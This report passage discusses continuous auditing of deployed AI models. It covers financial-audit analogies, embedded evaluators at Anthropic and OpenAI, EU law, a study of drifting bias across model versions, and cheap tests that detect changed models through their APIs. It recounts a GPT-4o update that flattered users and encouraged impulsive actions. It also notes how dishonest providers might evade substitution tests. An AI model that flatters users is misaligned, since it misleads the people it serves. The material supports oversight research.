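A set of test questions can become less useful with repeated use, whereas an auditor can check the billing equation every night for years without making the check any less useful. McGregor and Hostetler write that developers who see the test data, or even just compare several models' scores on it, can end up fitting the system to the test. They therefore want a separate team to keep the data private and control the release of scores. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions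 without consent.

The accounting model can still be useful for AI. Accountants also use statistical expectations, and have had to tolerate the false alarms. And many records around a model do have to match. Every refund in the payment system should have an approval, no refund should exceed the limit, and the model version in use should be the one on the certificate. Software can check every case, much as the Siemens software checked settings. The analogy is strongest for such controls, which is also where Gomez and colleagues would use continuous auditing. It is weakest for judging whether the model's answers are good, which may be what customers care about most.

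### Who audits the automated auditor?

If people cannot fully understand or predict an AI system, they may not understand the software that audits it either. That software would then need an audit, as would whatever audited it, and so on. Minkkinen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest several ways to stop the regress. Auditors could keep their software much simpler than the systems it checks, or have it certified. A company could also divide responsibility among managers, risk staff and internal auditors, as in the IIA's three lines model.

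Simple audit software works well for comparing a setting with its correct value, because a person can verify the program. It is less useful for judging thousands of free-text answers. An auditor who uses a second AI model to judge them then has to verify that model too, which is much of the original problem.

For such cases it helps to test the auditing software by its results. Srivastava's scheduled challenge deliberately creates a failure and checks whether the monitor detects it, much as Kogan and his co-authors planted errors in purchasing records. Even a perfect score may prove little. In the invented refund example, the monitoring passes all ten drills, but its true success rate could still be only about 69%.

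Accounting researchers had proposed a more institutional answer years earlier. In *Restoring auditor credibility* (2004), Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi suggested a "black box" log, a secure record of auditors' actions and choices that a third party could examine. The log would make it harder for auditors to drop an inconvenient test unnoticed, though it would not prove that they had chosen the right tests. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Both proposals end the regress of auditors checking auditors with an institution that people are prepared to trust, roughly as financial auditing does.

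### Permanent access and independence

Continuous auditing needs continuous access, and an auditor who is always inside a company may grow too close to it. Because of the access required, Minkkinen and colleagues thought the method would suit internal auditors best, at least at first. Brundage and colleagues argue that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They are therefore asking external auditors to audit AI companies continuously, a practice that external auditors of financial accounts mostly never adopted.

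Brundage and colleagues take their safeguards largely from finance. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company, payment should not depend on the findings, and no single client should provide a material share of the auditor's income. Other professions often cap that share at 10% or 15%. An auditor whose only clients were six leading AI developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, so Brundage and colleagues concede that the usual limits may be hard to meet.

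Two AI companies have recently tried giving outsiders long-term access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access"; Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

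SE Gyges (2026) had rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before those terms came out. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave. The ban on vetoes protects what METR publishes, but it does not settle whether METR is independent enough or give it the security of a bank examiner, whom the bank cannot ask to leave.

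METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they must trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions. Readers of a company's audited accounts must also trust the auditor, because they never see the auditor's working papers. The difference is that an official body can inspect financial auditors' work.

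OpenAI announced similar agreements in November 2026 with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays are a particular problem for a continuous audit, because the company may have replaced the model by the time the findings are published.

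Neither arrangement yet meets the 1999 definition of continuous auditing, which requires a stream of prompt conclusions. Embedded evaluators have so far gained the access needed to produce them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires post-market monitoring, which resembles continuous auditing. According to Minkkinen and colleagues, the 2021 proposal would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to draw up a monitoring plan and document each system's performance for as long as it was in use. The proposal did not specify how to do this in practice, and they expected it to create demand for continuous auditing tools. Article 72 of the adopted Act keeps this duty with the provider, who must collect and analyse performance data to judge whether the system still complies with the law.

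Under Article 72, providers check their own systems, so this is continuous monitoring in the accounting sense. An independent auditor could use the records, but the article does not require one.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Post-market monitoring applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice that duty is delayed until the same dates.

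The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and many of the leading developers have signed it. The code requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage those risks. Gomez and colleagues note that it lets each company decide who does the checking.

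## What repeated tests of deployed AI models show

Continuous auditing is worthwhile only if deployed models change often and substantially enough to make a periodic audit misleading. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether they do by running the same fairness audit three times over 13 months.

Each model played a venture capitalist. It read a short pitch for a start-up, with the founder's name and university, and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. Within each comparison the pitch stayed the same and only the founder varied. Facchini paired each of 36 names with each of six universities to make 216 founders. The names were chosen to suggest a gender and one of six origins, and three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua). Each model judged every founder 25 times, so a full run took 5,400 calls.

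Facchini tested models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek in September 2025, and added one from Anthropic in September 2026. A third wave in October 2026 used six different pitches and brought the total to 248,400 calls. The main measure was how much more money the models gave to graduates of elite universities. Facchini chose this premium because it was large enough for a change to show, and does not argue that it is unfair.

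An audit of a rented model can become outdated in two ways. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, for example with a new safety filter, while the model behind the name stays the same. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

### The same name a year later

A year later, Facchini could still access only one of the four models from 2025 under the same name, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Facchini had requested it by a dated name that is meant to fix the version. Facchini compared nine effects: the premiums for an elite university and for women, five differences by origin, and two by the university's country. Taken together, the nine had shifted, and a shift at least that large would turn up in about one comparison in 200 if nothing had changed (p = 0.005).

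In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average. The amounts had a standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread, of about €36,000. Dividing the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d, which was 0.47. A year later, the elite premium had fallen to €12,966 (d = 0.37). An advantage for French names over White American ones fell from d = 0.30 to zero.

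The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation. But a model's answers about one name tend to resemble each other, and 36 names are a small sample. When Facchini treated the names as the observations and corrected for testing nine effects at once, no single effect had clearly changed. An auditor could therefore report that the overall pattern had shifted, but not which effects had changed. A separate test ruled out a change in the elite premium as large as 0.20, so the shift was modest.

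Facchini ran GPT-4.1 again five weeks later and found no detectable difference, with the elite premium at 0.38. This makes it less likely that the change over the year was just noise between runs. The prompts were identical to the last character, but the 2025 records do not show which model answered, so Facchini could not tell whether the change came from version drift or a silent replacement.

Two newer models were less steady. The premium in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and this change did survive the strict correction. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had moved almost as much within a single run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not say how much variation is normal. An auditor would need to find that out from several runs close together before treating any difference as a change.

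### When a new model takes over

Facchini also compared each of the four 2025 models with the successor its provider offered. The nine effects differed in all four pairs. Only the OpenAI pair were tested on the same day, so the differences in the other three pairs could partly reflect the year between the tests.

In DeepSeek's new model, the elite advantage among founders who received money shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in who got funded at all grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have recorded an improvement and missed the wider gap in who got funded. Mistral's result depends on whether the gap is measured in euros or standard deviations. The gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less.

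The direction of the bias, by contrast, hardly changed. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. Across the six pitches tested in October, it held up in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that the bias is a property of this class of models, but that the evidence for it applies only to one model on one date. If so, auditing several successive models could support a lasting claim that such models favour elite graduates, but not a lasting estimate of how much.

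Facchini developed this theory after seeing the first two waves, so those results are consistent with it but do not test it independently. The study also used only one task, and models that screen job applicants or answer customers might change more or less.

### How much warning providers give

Facchini then read the public documentation and terms of five providers and of Together AI, the platform that hosted the DeepSeek model.

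| Company | Stated minimum notice before retiring a generally available model | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1 got 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411 got 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still in service |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1 withdrawn in May 2026 |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash got 3.5 months |

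Facchini could compare policy with practice only for OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either applied. The notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the public contracts promises a stable model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. Facchini was the only person to classify the passages, with help from a language model, so nobody has checked the classification independently.

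Product drift leaves a dated record. In October 2026, Google noted in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Version drift usually leaves no such record. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure settings a few times a year and that these changes can alter a model's output, but it doesn't list the dates.

### A year's validity or a trigger

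Under Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, employers who use AI tools in hiring must have an outside auditor check those tools for bias. The result counts as evidence for up to a year. If the tool runs on a rented model, the provider could retire that model within any of the notice periods in the table, and the audit would still be formally valid. Facchini tested investment decisions, not hiring, so the study shows that a year is long enough for an audit to become wrong, but not that this has happened to any New York audit.

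Facchini wants regulators to tie new audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval. Triggers would include a retirement notice, an announced redirect, and a change in the identifying code that a server returns. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which version produced it. Companies that rent a model would use a fixed version where they can and record which version answered each request.

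Triggers like these suit product drift better than version drift, because they work only when someone announces the change or can see it. When Claude's premium rose in October 2026, the version name in its responses stayed the same. A company relying on triggers alone would have had no reason to test again, so it also needs scheduled tests.

### Changes that the companies' own tests missed

A provider can know what it changed, test the result and still miss a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but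 OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' positive response.

Staff who watched early use and read users' feedback saw the problem clearly within two days of the full release. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Running the same tests more often would not have helped, because none of them measured what had gone wrong. CPAS had the same weakness because its rules were written in advance. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, so its customers had no announcement to prompt a new check.

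Anthropic accidentally degraded some of its models' answers in August and September 2025. *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) lists one bug that degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September, and another that affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The company said detailed user reports had helped it find them. It later described three bugs in all, which at their peak affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

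According to Anthropic's postmortem, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the company's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations with problems.

Another reason faults that affect only some requests are hard to find by testing is that the unaffected requests dilute their effect on the overall score. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of test questions right, and a bug lowers that to 80% on 16% of requests. The overall score falls only to 88.4%. A tester would need about 5,900 questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level.

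In a later case, users again noticed problems first, although the model itself had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. It had found nothing wrong with the instruction in weeks of internal testing, but when it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

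In all these cases, users' reports helped reveal what the tests had missed. The cases cannot show how often such tests fail, because companies rarely publish anything about bad updates they stopped in time. They do suggest that a continuous audit should track user complaints as well as test scores.

### Detecting a changed model from outside

Because a full audit is an expensive way to check whether a model has changed, researchers have developed cheaper tests that customers or auditors can run through the provider's interface (API).

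One of these relies on probabilities. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability before choosing one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months, and asked for one token back. The figures fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods:

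*S = average, over all tokens returned, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|*

They flagged a change only if *S* exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Their tracking adds up to 42.8 years of observation across the endpoints, or roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons. With the usual, looser threshold of 5%, that many comparisons would produce almost 19,000 false alarms, far worse than the alarm floods at Siemens.

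With the strict threshold, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of them. Two of the companies they asked declined to share details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. They found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. This does not contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because their tracking ended in 2025 and a small or gradual change could have stayed below the threshold.

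Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives tested. The method was also better than either alternative at distinguishing 290 slightly altered models from the originals in laboratory tests. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

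Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removed that requirement by looking for inputs for which a model gives two next tokens almost equal probability. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always gives the same first token, so a small change in its parameters has no visible effect. When two tokens are nearly tied, the same change can favor one of them and shift the mix of answers. To find these inputs, the researchers send many random ones three times each and keep those that produce different answers. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and found that it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of the answers.

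Other tests look for a provider or reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 financially worthwhile substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for repeated use. A test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 16, and an auditor who ran it weekly would wrongly accuse an honest reseller about nine times a year.

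*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers might evade tests by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model, or by mixing answers from both models to make the difference harder to detect.

None of these methods can show an auditor whether a change matters. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a method based on ordinary generated text and acknowledges that the method cannot identify why an application has started to behave differently. A check on the API would have missed the Claude Code faults, which Anthropic found did not affect its API.

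There are hardly any measurements yet of AI agents that employees build themselves. In *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, Levy and Berger (2026) propose checks that run on a schedule or after a change, for example to see whether an agent can still reach its documents and whether anyone is still responsible for it. Their prototype gave the expected finding in all six scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and did not measure false alarms or missed faults.

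### What weekly audits would cost

If an auditor repeated Facchini's audit of one model every week for a year and compared each run with the original, testing nine effects each time would produce 468 tests. At the 5% level, about 23 of them would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. The year's audits would take 280,800 calls, more than Facchini made in the whole study.

Here too, a stricter threshold means more missed changes. With names as the observations, Facchini's design has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the elite premium only if the change is at least 0.18. Correcting for nine tests raises this minimum to 0.23, and correcting for all 468 would raise it to about 0.33, or 70% of the original premium. The fall of 0.10 that Facchini measured would almost certainly go unnoticed in any one week. An auditor could still detect lasting changes by combining several weeks of data,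 so the stricter threshold would mainly delay their detection, but a fault that lasted a month, like Anthropic's in 2025, might be over by then.

The auditor could instead test all nine effects jointly once a week. At the 5% level, those 52 tests would produce two or three false alarms a year on average. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5% would require a threshold of roughly p = 0.001, and the shift in GPT-4.1, at p = 0.005, would not have met it.

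Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest a cheaper, two-stage arrangement. A simple test runs every hour, and an alarm triggers a closer investigation. At the average rate of suspected changes they found, an auditor would need to repeat the 5,400-call audit about once a year for each model. That is as often as New York requires, but the audit would come soon after a suspected change instead of on a fixed date.
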